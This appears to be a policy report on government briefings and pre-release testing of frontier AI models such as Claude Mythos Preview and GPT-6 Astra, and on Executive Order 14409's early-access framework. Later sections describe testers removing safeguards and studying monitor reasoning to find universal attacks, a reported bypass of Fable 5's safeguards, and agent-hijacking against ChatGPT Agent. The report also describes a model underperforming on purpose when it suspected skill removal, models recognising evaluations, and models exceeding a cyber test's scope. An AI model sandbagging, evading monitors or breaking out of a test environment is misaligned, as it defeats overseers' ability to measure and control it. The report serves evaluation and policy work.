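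In the week of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to two unnamed sources in RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks*. By then, information about the model was already public. Bloomberg Government, in *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI*, noted that none of Anthropic's published examples related specifically to financial institutions. Banks do, however, use the same browsers and operating systems as everyone else. When asked in May whether the alarm was justified, neither Amodei nor JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, answered directly, according to Fortune (2026), though Dimon called cyber his bank's biggest risk and Amodei called the dangers "very real".

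The White House soon opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to the model from roughly 50 companies to 120, citing security, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Officials also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both the added companies and the government, but Anthropic denied this in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes several weeks of close collaboration beforehand with the US government and others, but does not make clear whether officials had dropped their objection.

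Officials linked the model to the White House's work on an executive order. One senior official called the model's preview and staged rollout a "red flashing light" that led to days of urgent calls, according to Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources. By early May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models and had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on its early plans, Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

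Later that month David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, persuaded Trump to scrap a planned order that would have required extended government review of models. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pushed for a scaled-back version, and Executive Order 14409 followed in June. These events are good evidence that Mythos Preview changed policy, but weaker evidence that the private briefings did. By May there was also a second model to worry about, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's capabilities, according to Axios.

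### What a direct briefing needs

A direct briefing works best when the company and the officials already know each other and both have staff with security clearances. One government office should be responsible for the matter. Both sides need a written record of what they heard and agreed, and someone has to follow up. In the Mythos case, most of these conditions were missing or disputed at some point.

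Anthropic had good relationships with parts of the government. One administration official told Axios that all the intelligence agencies used its products (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). But the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, and Amodei refused to drop limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. By April the litigation had left Anthropic unable to take Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

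Some agencies that wanted to use Mythos Preview therefore asked the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the White House, whether they were allowed to. The office replied that it was looking into the matter. Amodei met Wiles and Bessent on 17 April, ten days after the announcement, and both sides tried to keep the Pentagon dispute separate, according to Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). The White House called it an "introductory meeting", which suggests that the earlier briefings had not created a relationship at that level. The Pentagon still affirmed its ban on Mythos on 3 September, Semafor reported in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

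Clearances matter because the government may know things about a flaw that the company does not. Nextgov points out that agencies stockpile exploits for their own hacking operations. An intelligence officer who recognises one of these exploits in a company's findings cannot discuss it with an employee without a clearance. Both companies evidently had people who could take part in the classified sessions for House staff. It is not public whether Anthropic's earlier briefings for agencies were classified.

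No single office seems to have been in charge at first. Anthropic briefed CISA and CAISI, Bessent dealt with the banks, and both the Treasury and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, negotiated over access. By 24 April the White House had asked Cairncross's office, ONCD, to coordinate the response with help from the NSA, according to people briefed on the work who were cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026). It was hard to tell from outside even whether CISA had the model. Axios' *Anthropic's peace talks* (2026) reported on 17 April that CISA was testing it, but four days later Axios reported that CISA did not have it. OpenAI had a more direct route in June, when Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). This route is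 quick but depends on the two men having a good working relationship.

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, days after its launch in June. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the launch. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said the company had known someone could bypass the safeguards and had released the model anyway. Neither side pointed to a document that would settle the matter. A short note of what officials had agreed to at each meeting would have shown whether "approval" meant consent or merely that nobody objected, though it would not have removed the disagreement about risk.

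Follow-up was weakest at CISA. Anthropic said it had briefed the agency before launch, but two sources told Axios that CISA still had no access to the model two weeks later. The NSA was already using it, and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, though Axios could not establish whether turmoil there explained the delay. The delay also mattered to infrastructure companies, whose security teams often rely on CISA to tell them which threats to deal with first. CAISI did not respond when reporters asked whether it would publish an analysis, although UK AISI had already published its test results.

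Organisations with access could meanwhile start fixing flaws, which an agency that has only heard a briefing cannot do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put almost a hundred engineers to work and fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had helped to find.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

By the time OpenAI consulted the government about GPT-6 Astra, officials were working on a more regular process. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in early August that the White House was developing confidential safety measures with companies, while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy. That month OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, the highest level in its risk rules. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official said OpenAI had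 "informed the administration of their plans to delay the release" (Mint, *Why is OpenAI slowing down the release*). On the official's account, OpenAI made its own decision to wait and then told the government, whereas the government had asked for limits with GPT-5.6.

Officials also reviewed Astra before its release. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Altman confirmed this to Axios and said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it". The White House has not published the framework, which can give officials access for up to 30 days. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long officials had Astra, which tests they ran or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

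OpenAI eventually concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, the company said that only a small group of testers would get the strongest cyber capabilities (Fried, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, 2026). Two days later, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and promised paying customers access in the following days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

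| | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Federal process at the time | No early-access framework | Voluntary framework, not public |
| Who confirms the contact | Anthropic, including a named co-founder | Altman, and an unnamed White House official |
| Known contact before release | Briefings; any testing before launch is unclear | Notice of a delay, then a review of the model |
| First users | About 50 organisations | A limited set of organisations |
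| Plans for wider release | None for this model | Paying customers within days, without the strongest cyber capabilities |

The consultation over Astra fits better with a regular process, and officials had a chance to check OpenAI's account for themselves, but the public knows even less about what the two sides discussed. The public knows less still about any briefings on later models. Anthropic's 6 October update to its Project Glasswing page covers security professionals' access to Claude Mythos 5.1 and other new models but does not mention any briefing of officials.

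### Responsible warning or sales pitch

Supporters of the Mythos briefings can point out that the danger was real. Mozilla's repairs show that the model found flaws that mattered, and Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones by June. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that Project Glasswing was "really necessary", because he expected freely downloadable models to catch up at finding bugs in about six months. Anthropic also gave up selling the model to the general public immediately. If a company with such a model says nothing, officials may not learn of the danger until a rival or a criminal has something similar.

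Critics thought Anthropic was using the model to win favor. One administration official accused the company of "fear tactics" and told Axios it was using "this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government". Altman spoke of "fear-based marketing". Anthropic had a lot to gain. It was fighting the Pentagon's label in court and had hired consultants with ties to Trump. In February Trump had accused the company of putting American lives at risk, but after Amodei's visit in April he said it was "shaping up". Anthropic also had a financial interest, since partners would pay for the model once their free credits ran out, and Exame cited a Bloomberg report that the government was encouraging Wall Street banks to test it.

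Altman's criticism is awkward for OpenAI, which did much the same thing that week when it demonstrated its own cyber model to dozens of federal specialists. Its head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, told them that OpenAI hoped to partner with government departments, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Both companies have also faced criticism that the regulations they support would make it harder for smaller rivals to compete.

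A briefing can be accurate and still serve the company that gives it. Results from Mozilla and other partners support Anthropic's main claim about the model. A company's motives matter more for what it leaves out, because a developer that wants customers and political allies has good reason to describe its model's power and less reason to discuss its own failures.

Officials also needed to hear about failures. In April Anthropic was investigating a Bloomberg report that outsiders had got into Mythos Preview, partly by using one person's access through a contractor. In June researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that Bessent heard about it from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who happened to raise it on a White House call about something else.

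## How government testing agreements work

The officials whom Anthropic briefed on Claude Mythos Preview could ask questions but had to rely on the company's answers. UK AISI could check some of those answers because it had access to the model and could run it against its own simulated networks. Government bodies usually get this kind of access through a testing agreement, in which a developer voluntarily lets them examine its models, ideally before release.

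| Stage | What happens | What it adds to a briefing |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The developer agrees to give access to future models | Officials have a claim to see a model before anyone knows what it can do |
| Checkpoint | The developer hands over one or more saved versions | Officials examine a specific model instead of a description |
| Access | Testers use the model remotely or in a secure government setting | Officials can ask questions the developer did not think of, or may not see |
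| Safeguards | The developer removes some or all of them | Officials learn what an attacker could do after getting past them |
| Tests | Testers set tasks, repeat them and score the results | Officials get evidence the developer did not select |
| Feedback | Testers report flaws, and the developer repairs them | Officials can improve the product and check the repair |
| Publication | Either side releases some of the findings | Outsiders can compare the developer's account with another one |

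### Signing up

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first American agreements in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

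The agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and joint research. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many of these took place before release, so the total is a better measure of CAISI's testing experience than of its early access to models.

Evaluators from agencies other than CAISI can take part in testing and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the government. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments. A weapons specialist may know that one detail in a model's answer solves a problem that has held back real weapons programmes, but may be unable to tell the company which detail it is. In a classified test, the specialist can ask the model about it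 directly, which a briefing does not allow.

Officials have little recourse if a company stops cooperating. The agreements are voluntary, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI had no permanent legal standing because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would provide it. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum testing time and no deadline for handing over a model. NIST praises the agreements' flexibility, which helps when models change quickly but also lets a developer offer only a few days of testing just before release.

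### Which version testers get

Different versions of a model may be strongest in different subjects. Anthropic tested several versions of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and found that some did better on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear questions while others did better on cyber attack or autonomous work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company counted the highest score any version achieved.

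If a government body can test only one version of a model, its biologists may receive the version that is best at hacking rather than the one that is best at biology. They will then underestimate the biological risk, even if they test it correctly. Testers in this position should ask for the developer's scores for every version and choose the one that did best in their own field.

The version officials test may also differ from the one customers get. UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before launch. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports no significant differences between the snapshots it shared and the final model on the behaviours the testers studied. UK AISI could not verify this itself before the launch.

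### Access with the safeguards off

A model's capabilities and its safeguards require different tests. To measure capability, testers want a "helpful-only" version, which answers requests that the public model would refuse. NIST reports that developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. Testers need the safeguards at least partly switched on to measure how well they work.

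OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an unusually full account of such access. From May 2025 UK AISI tried to break OpenAI's defences against biological misuse, including those in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI gave the testers:

- helpful-only versions of its models
- prototypes of safeguards that it had not made public
- its internal policy on biological misuse
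- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger
- tests with certain safeguards, and the system that bans accounts, switched off

Switching off one safeguard at a time shows testers whether the others work. If a filter catches every attack, testers can't tell whether the monitor behind it would have caught any. Testers can also read the monitor's written reasoning to see why it let a harmful request through, then look for other requests that exploit the same mistake.

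Testers who have inside information and protection from bans will find weaknesses that most attackers would miss. OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would have neither advantage. Towards the end of its work, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it triggered many warnings that would probably have gotten an ordinary user banned. A report that testers broke the safeguards therefore means little unless it also describes the help they had.

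Access also varies between developers. When UK AISI tested several models for signs that they would sabotage safety research, it could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5.

### What UK AISI found in Mythos Preview

The most informative public result from a government test comes from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. The testers had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over fully, starting with reconnaissance and moving across several machines and parts of the network. UK AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

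The testers gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps over 10 attempts.

UK AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. In May, its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

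It is tempting to conclude that the model had become twice as good within weeks, but luck has a large effect on a score from ten attempts. A 95% interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For k successes in n attempts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the widely used Wilson formula puts the two ends of the range at:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

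For 3 successes in 10, this comes to (0.3 + 0.192 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, or 11% to 60%. For 6 in 10, it comes to (0.6 + 0.192 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or 31% to 83%.

| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Mythos Preview, April result | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May result | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
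| GPT-5.5, May result | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |

The intervals for the two Mythos checkpoints overlap between 31% and 60%, so a true rate of 45% for both could easily have produced both scores. Randomly dividing the 9 successes and 11 failures between the checkpoints, ten attempts to each, would put one at least three successes ahead about 37% of the time.

The test was too small to show whether the two checkpoints differed, so the overlap does not prove that they were equally good. Testers would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to reliably distinguish a true rate of 30% from one of 60%. That could take four billion tokens per checkpoint and more of the testers' time.

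UK AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial equipment, provides better evidence of improvement. The earlier checkpoint could not complete it, but the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts. The difference could still be due to chance, though the results on both networks suggest improvement.

### What an official can conclude

An official can conclude from 3 successes in 10 attempts that the model is able to take over a network like this one without human help, though a single success would have been enough to show that. Ten attempts are too few to establish that it succeeds 30% of the time, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. From 6 successes in 10, the official can conclude that the newer checkpoint succeeds fairly often, but not that it succeeds more than half the time, since its true rate could be as low as 31%.

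Even the lowest of these rates would be worrying, because an attacker can try again. At a true rate of 11%, ten independent attempts would give an attacker about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts, which is more likely in the simulation than in a real company. UK AISI's networks had no active defenders, and the test did not penalise the model for actions that would have triggered a security alert. The testers therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it has access to them. They could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended network.

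Either score is reason enough to tell operators of weakly defended networks to install updates and tighten access, as UK AISI advised in April. The difference between the scores matters more to an official deciding whether safeguards that were adequate for the earlier checkpoint are still adequate for the newer one. That official should ask for more test attempts before relying on either score.

### How a finding ages

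The finding that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial network, was out of date within weeks. UK AISI had warned against treating the failure as evidence that the model could not attack industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the simulation and had little chance to show what it could do with that equipment. An official who read only the result in April might have told power companies that they had some time.

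Findings that a model cannot do something are especially likely to become outdated. A later checkpoint may learn the skill, or the same checkpoint may succeed with a larger token budget. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. A success remains true of the checkpoint that achieved it, although the developer may later add safeguards that make it harder to repeat.

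The choice of checkpoint can also change how two companies' models compare. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that sceptics of Anthropic's claims pointed to GPT-5.5's similar scores on several cyber benchmarks. In UK AISI's simulated company network, GPT-5.5 matched the earlier Mythos checkpoint but did half as well as the newer one. Ten attempts are too few to show which comparison is more accurate.

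An assessment of how a model compares with others would soon be out of date even if the developer never changed the model. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows about 2.4-fold in six months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later exceeded the trend. Officials should therefore record the checkpoint, date and token budget for each finding, and ask for a new test whenever the developer makes a significant change.

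### From findings to repairs

Testing also lets officials make a model safer even when they have no power over its release. In July 2025, CAISI found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have remotely controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in.

CAISI's experts at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, which tricks an AI system into following someone else's instructions, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. A briefing from OpenAI would not have uncovered the flaws, because OpenAI did not know about them.

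CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and used it to learn how the system worked, but it did its attack testing after the product was released. The flaws were fixed quickly once CAISI found them, but customers may have been exposed to them before that.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards on a better schedule, starting in May 2025 and continuing through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The testers attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers attacked it again. They sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by correcting its policy enforcement or retraining classifiers. It also fixed settings that had let people put harmful material into the system, or get it out, without triggering moderation.

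These accounts come from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. They are still fairly credible, because the company admits that outsiders broke into its product about half the time and that its own tests had missed the problem. OpenAI also reports that UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger, but nobody has published a measure of how much harder they became to break.

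### How much time testers get

Government testers have often had only a few days with a model. The figures below come partly from Anthropic's system cards and partly from miclchen's list, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled the list and a human spot-checked it, so the UK AISI figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 warrant some caution.

| Model | Launch | UK AISI | CAISI |
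|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Access seven days before launch | No duration found |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Eight days, from 13 November | A one-week window, with at least two or three days of attack testing |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Three working days | A one-week window |

The list covers only cases where someone disclosed the time, and other launches may have gone differently. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by miclchen, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and test methods. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6.

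Some tests take longer than a few days. When Anthropic measured how much Opus 4.6 helped experts plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, participants had three days for the task alone, and graders then had to score their work. A government body with three working days could not run that study. It could ask the model prepared questions instead, but it would learn less about how much a person could achieve with the model.

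Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models for deception, decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. A government tester under the same time pressure may prefer to share what findings it has, as UK AISI did with Sonnet 4.5. Those findings appeared in the system card as "preliminary", and Anthropic acknowledged that it had asked for them on "fairly short notice".

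*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the release, argues that a few days are not enough and that the pressure is growing because Anthropic now releases models only a month or two apart. A fixed period of 20 business days would take up much of that interval, and companies could reasonably object that it would delay many models that turn out to be harmless.

Continuous access avoids some of this conflict. UK AISI already knew OpenAI's safeguards well when GPT-5 was ready, because it had been attacking earlier versions for about three months. OpenAI concluded that ongoing work can go deeper than a single evaluation before launch. The approach suits safeguards better than capabilities, because a company carries safeguards over from one model to the next, while testers have to measure capabilities again in each new model.

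### When there is no test before release

In September 2026 Anthropic did not give UK AISI its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before release, though the institute was to receive it later. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, only selected US organisations could use the model then. This limited how many people were exposed to any flaw an outside test would have found.

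A year earlier, Anthropic had described much closer cooperation, in which government researchers received systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information and early safeguards. Their findings led Anthropic to change its defences. UK AISI can still find problems in Mythos 5.1 once it has access, but, as eWeek points out, it was not involved when Anthropic could still have changed the safeguards before launch.

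The case also shows that an established relationship does not guarantee timely access. UK AISI had worked with Anthropic's models for more than a year and had published some of the best evidence for the company's claims about Mythos Preview, but it had no right to see the next model on time.

### What the public learns

UK AISI published enough about Mythos Preview for outsiders to calculate the intervals above and judge the result themselves. Governments publish much less about most of their tests. CAISI has released results for only a small part of its work, and the public account of other tests is often a short passage in the developer's own system card.

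Anthropic's Opus 4.6 card, for example, reports that CAISI and other US government partners spent a week examining whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and useful ideas to biology experts, but it does not give their results. It does give results for Anthropic's own virus study, in which participants who used the model made 6.6 critical errors on average. Anthropic would have considered the risk threshold reached only if the average had been below 1.8.

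CAISI may have good reasons not to publish its findings, since a weapons maker could learn from detailed results which questions to ask. But outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was below the threshold, disagreed, or ran out of time. It would help outsiders if CAISI said whether its findings were consistent with the developer's, and this would reveal almost nothing to an attacker.

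Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises this objection to the NSA's classified cyber benchmark, which the NSA sets and applies without outside validation. In any unpublished test, a faulty scoring rule or a poorly chosen checkpoint can go unnoticed because only the testers and the developer see the details.

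### What testing cannot do

Neither CAISI nor UK AISI can block a release under these agreements. If a developer wants to go ahead despite a serious finding, the government has to persuade it not to or use a power from outside the agreements. Because the developer sets the terms of access, a company that wanted a favourable result could give testers only an early checkpoint, and only for three days. No public evidence shows that any company has done this on purpose, but a busy launch schedule can have the same effect.

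Test results can be less reliable when a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave better than it would with customers. UK AISI found that the Sonnet 4.5 snapshot mentioned without prompting that it might be in an evaluation in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. However, when UK AISI asked the snapshot directly to tell tests from real use, it did no better than its predecessors.

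The greater worry for capability findings is that a model might do badly on purpose. Apollo found evidence that Sonnet 4.5 did this when clues in the task suggested that a high score would lead to the removal of its skills. Anthropic later looked for the same problem in Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and separately those linked to refusal, while the model answered two sets of biology questions. The scores did not change significantly, which is reassuring about those questions but provides little evidence about long cyber attacks.

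Testing dangerous skills can also cause harm. On 3 August 2026, UK AISI told OpenAI that in a routine cyber evaluation, begun on 25 July, models from OpenAI and another company had in some cases gone beyond the scope of the test. UK AISI had been using controlled networks that imitate real ones. The better a model is at breaking into networks, the more likely it is to find a way out of a simulated one, and testers who remove its safeguards remove one thing that might stop it. Testing agreements therefore need to settle who watches the model during a test, when to stop the test and how quickly to tell the developer if something goes wrong.

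## The US framework for up to thirty days of early access

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, came closer to setting a timetable for early access than CAISI's agreements with developers did. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with strong cyber capabilities. The framework would let developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. These partners are organisations that receive a model before the public does, often so they can repair their own systems. Officials finished the framework by 1 August, but the White House has not published it, so outsiders have to rely on the text of the order and on unnamed people who described the framework to reporters.

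### Section 3, clause by clause

The Federal Register carries the official text of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 puts three departments in charge: the Treasury; Homeland Security, acting through CISA; and the Department of War (the order's name for the Defense Department), acting through the NSA. They must consult several others, including the national cyber director and the Commerce Department, which acts through NIST. CAISI is part of NIST, but Section 3 gives it no role of its own.

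Clause (a) requires the departments to develop a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models. A benchmark is a set of tasks with rules for scoring them. The departments must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and others, but does not need their agreement.

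Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training models on its tasks and foreign hackers from learning which attacks worry American officials most. But it also means that developers cannot score their own models in advance or check surprising results. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is above the threshold without learning why.

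Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, objected that developers cannot opt out of this step. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. He is right about the text, because nothing in clause (a) depends on the developer's consent. But the NSA can hardly benchmark an unreleased model it has not been given. A company that declines the program may therefore get its label only after the launch, too late for early access.

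Clause (b) describes the voluntary part. Under one of its three elements, developers can ask the government to determine whether a model under development is covered. The order does not specify what they must provide, who runs the benchmark or how soon they will get an answer.

Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The framework must protect the model's confidentiality and the developer's intellectual property, guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, and limit what officials may do with the model. These protections matter because a thief who copied the model at this stage would have it before most defenders did. However, under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. If a model leaked from a government computer, the developer could not sue under the order and would have to rely on a contract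 or another law.

Finally, developers can "collaborate" with the government to choose the trusted partners. Under the order, this early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order includes no criteria for choosing partners and no way to settle a disagreement. Accounts of GPT-5.6 already differed over whether officials had approved OpenAI's partners or only seen a list, and the word "collaborate" could describe either.

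Under clause (c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models, so officials cannot cite the section as a legal basis for blocking a launch. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, however, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Anthropic's models later that month.

### When the thirty days run

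In the order, the 30 days run up to the date on which developers plan to release a model to "other trusted partners", and the public release may come weeks later. Press accounts often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Breaking Defense wrote of access "for 30 days prior to publication", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* described previews for the government before models reach the public.

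Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to its partners on 1 March 2027 and to the public four weeks later. The four-week gap is an assumption, since the order does not specify one.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before 30 January 2027 | The developer asks whether the model is covered, and the NSA director decides |
| 30 January | Earliest start of the government's access |
| 1 March | Planned release to other trusted partners |
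| 29 March | Public release |

Officials could have the model up to 58 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead of from partner access, officials would get the model on 27 February, only two days before the partners. They would then have little time to help choose the partners or to warn the developer of a reason to withhold the model from them.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could hand the model over on 22 February, giving officials one week, and still comply with the order. Officials who want more time can ask for it under a CAISI agreement, because those agreements set no upper limit.

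The order does not address postponed releases. If the developer gave access on 30 January and then postponed the partner release to 15 March, the gap between access and release would be 44 days. The order does not specify whether the developer could withdraw the model on the thirtieth day or whether officials could keep testing until the new date.

### From ninety days to thirty

The draft order that Trump scrapped in May, hours before he was due to sign it, had a 90-day period. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. If those 90 days had been counted from the same event, access in the example could have started on 1 December 2026.

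Sacks, who had opposed the draft, called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could comply without delaying their releases. Ninety days would have been longer than the usual gap between Anthropic's recent models.

Even 30 days can be too long for a company that moves quickly. Many of Anthropic's partners had Claude Mythos Preview several weeks before it was announced on 7 April 2026. If that means three weeks, they had it by 17 March, and 30 days of government access before then would have had to begin on 15 February, nine days before Anthropic started using the model itself. Anthropic could have avoided a delay only by giving officials less time, which the order allows. Sacks's claim is therefore correct, but a company in a hurry would comply by shortening the test.

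A full 30 days would still be a clear improvement on the few days testers have often had. In the example, the period contains 19 working days, excluding weekends and a federal holiday. Even this maximum is one working day short of the minimum in the European code of practice.

### What companies learned in August

On 3 August a White House official said that the framework had been ready by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, officials went through the final version with a larger group. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others attended, and that the companies there agreed to the arrangement. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*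 reports that officials did not let the companies scan or photograph the document, so they are largely relying on memory.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* gives the most detailed account of the framework's contents, citing several people briefed on the meetings. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", and one source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean".

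The reported definition does not match the order well. The NSA's benchmark covers only cyber capability, but a model that helps people make biological weapons could also be a national security risk. If officials use the wider term, they need a way to judge such models, and the order does not provide one.

The standard for "state-of-the-art" also rises as models improve. A model covered in August may no longer be covered in December, once several rivals have overtaken it, although it would be just as capable of breaking into a hospital's network. A fixed level of capability would avoid this problem but would cover more and more models as the industry improved. The classified threshold may already be a fixed level, in which case a company would have to meet two different tests.

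Axios reports that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The officials' findings will then apply to the product customers get, and companies will not have to explain half-trained versions. But officials will also learn about dangerous capabilities late. If they find a serious problem in the last week of a 30-day window, the developer has to fix it within days or postpone the release.

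During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Axios' sources also said that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a major restriction, because companies normally use those weeks to finish safeguards and often use unreleased models for their own work. The phrase could also refer to government employees, which would fit the order's requirement to protect against insider risk.

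Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. This brings in more expertise, but a developer may get conflicting advice unless somebody is in charge. For example, CISA might want the defenders of power networks to get a model quickly, while the NSA might want as few people as possible to have it.

### What remained unknown

Companies that attended the briefings still had basic questions after OpenAI had released Astra in September. Sources told Axios that they did not know how to contact the government, who would review or have access to the models, or how to tell whether a model was covered. Other gaps affect people outside the process as well:

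- **Start and end of the review.** The order does not define what starts the clock, what would justify an extension or what happens when time runs out, as De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out.
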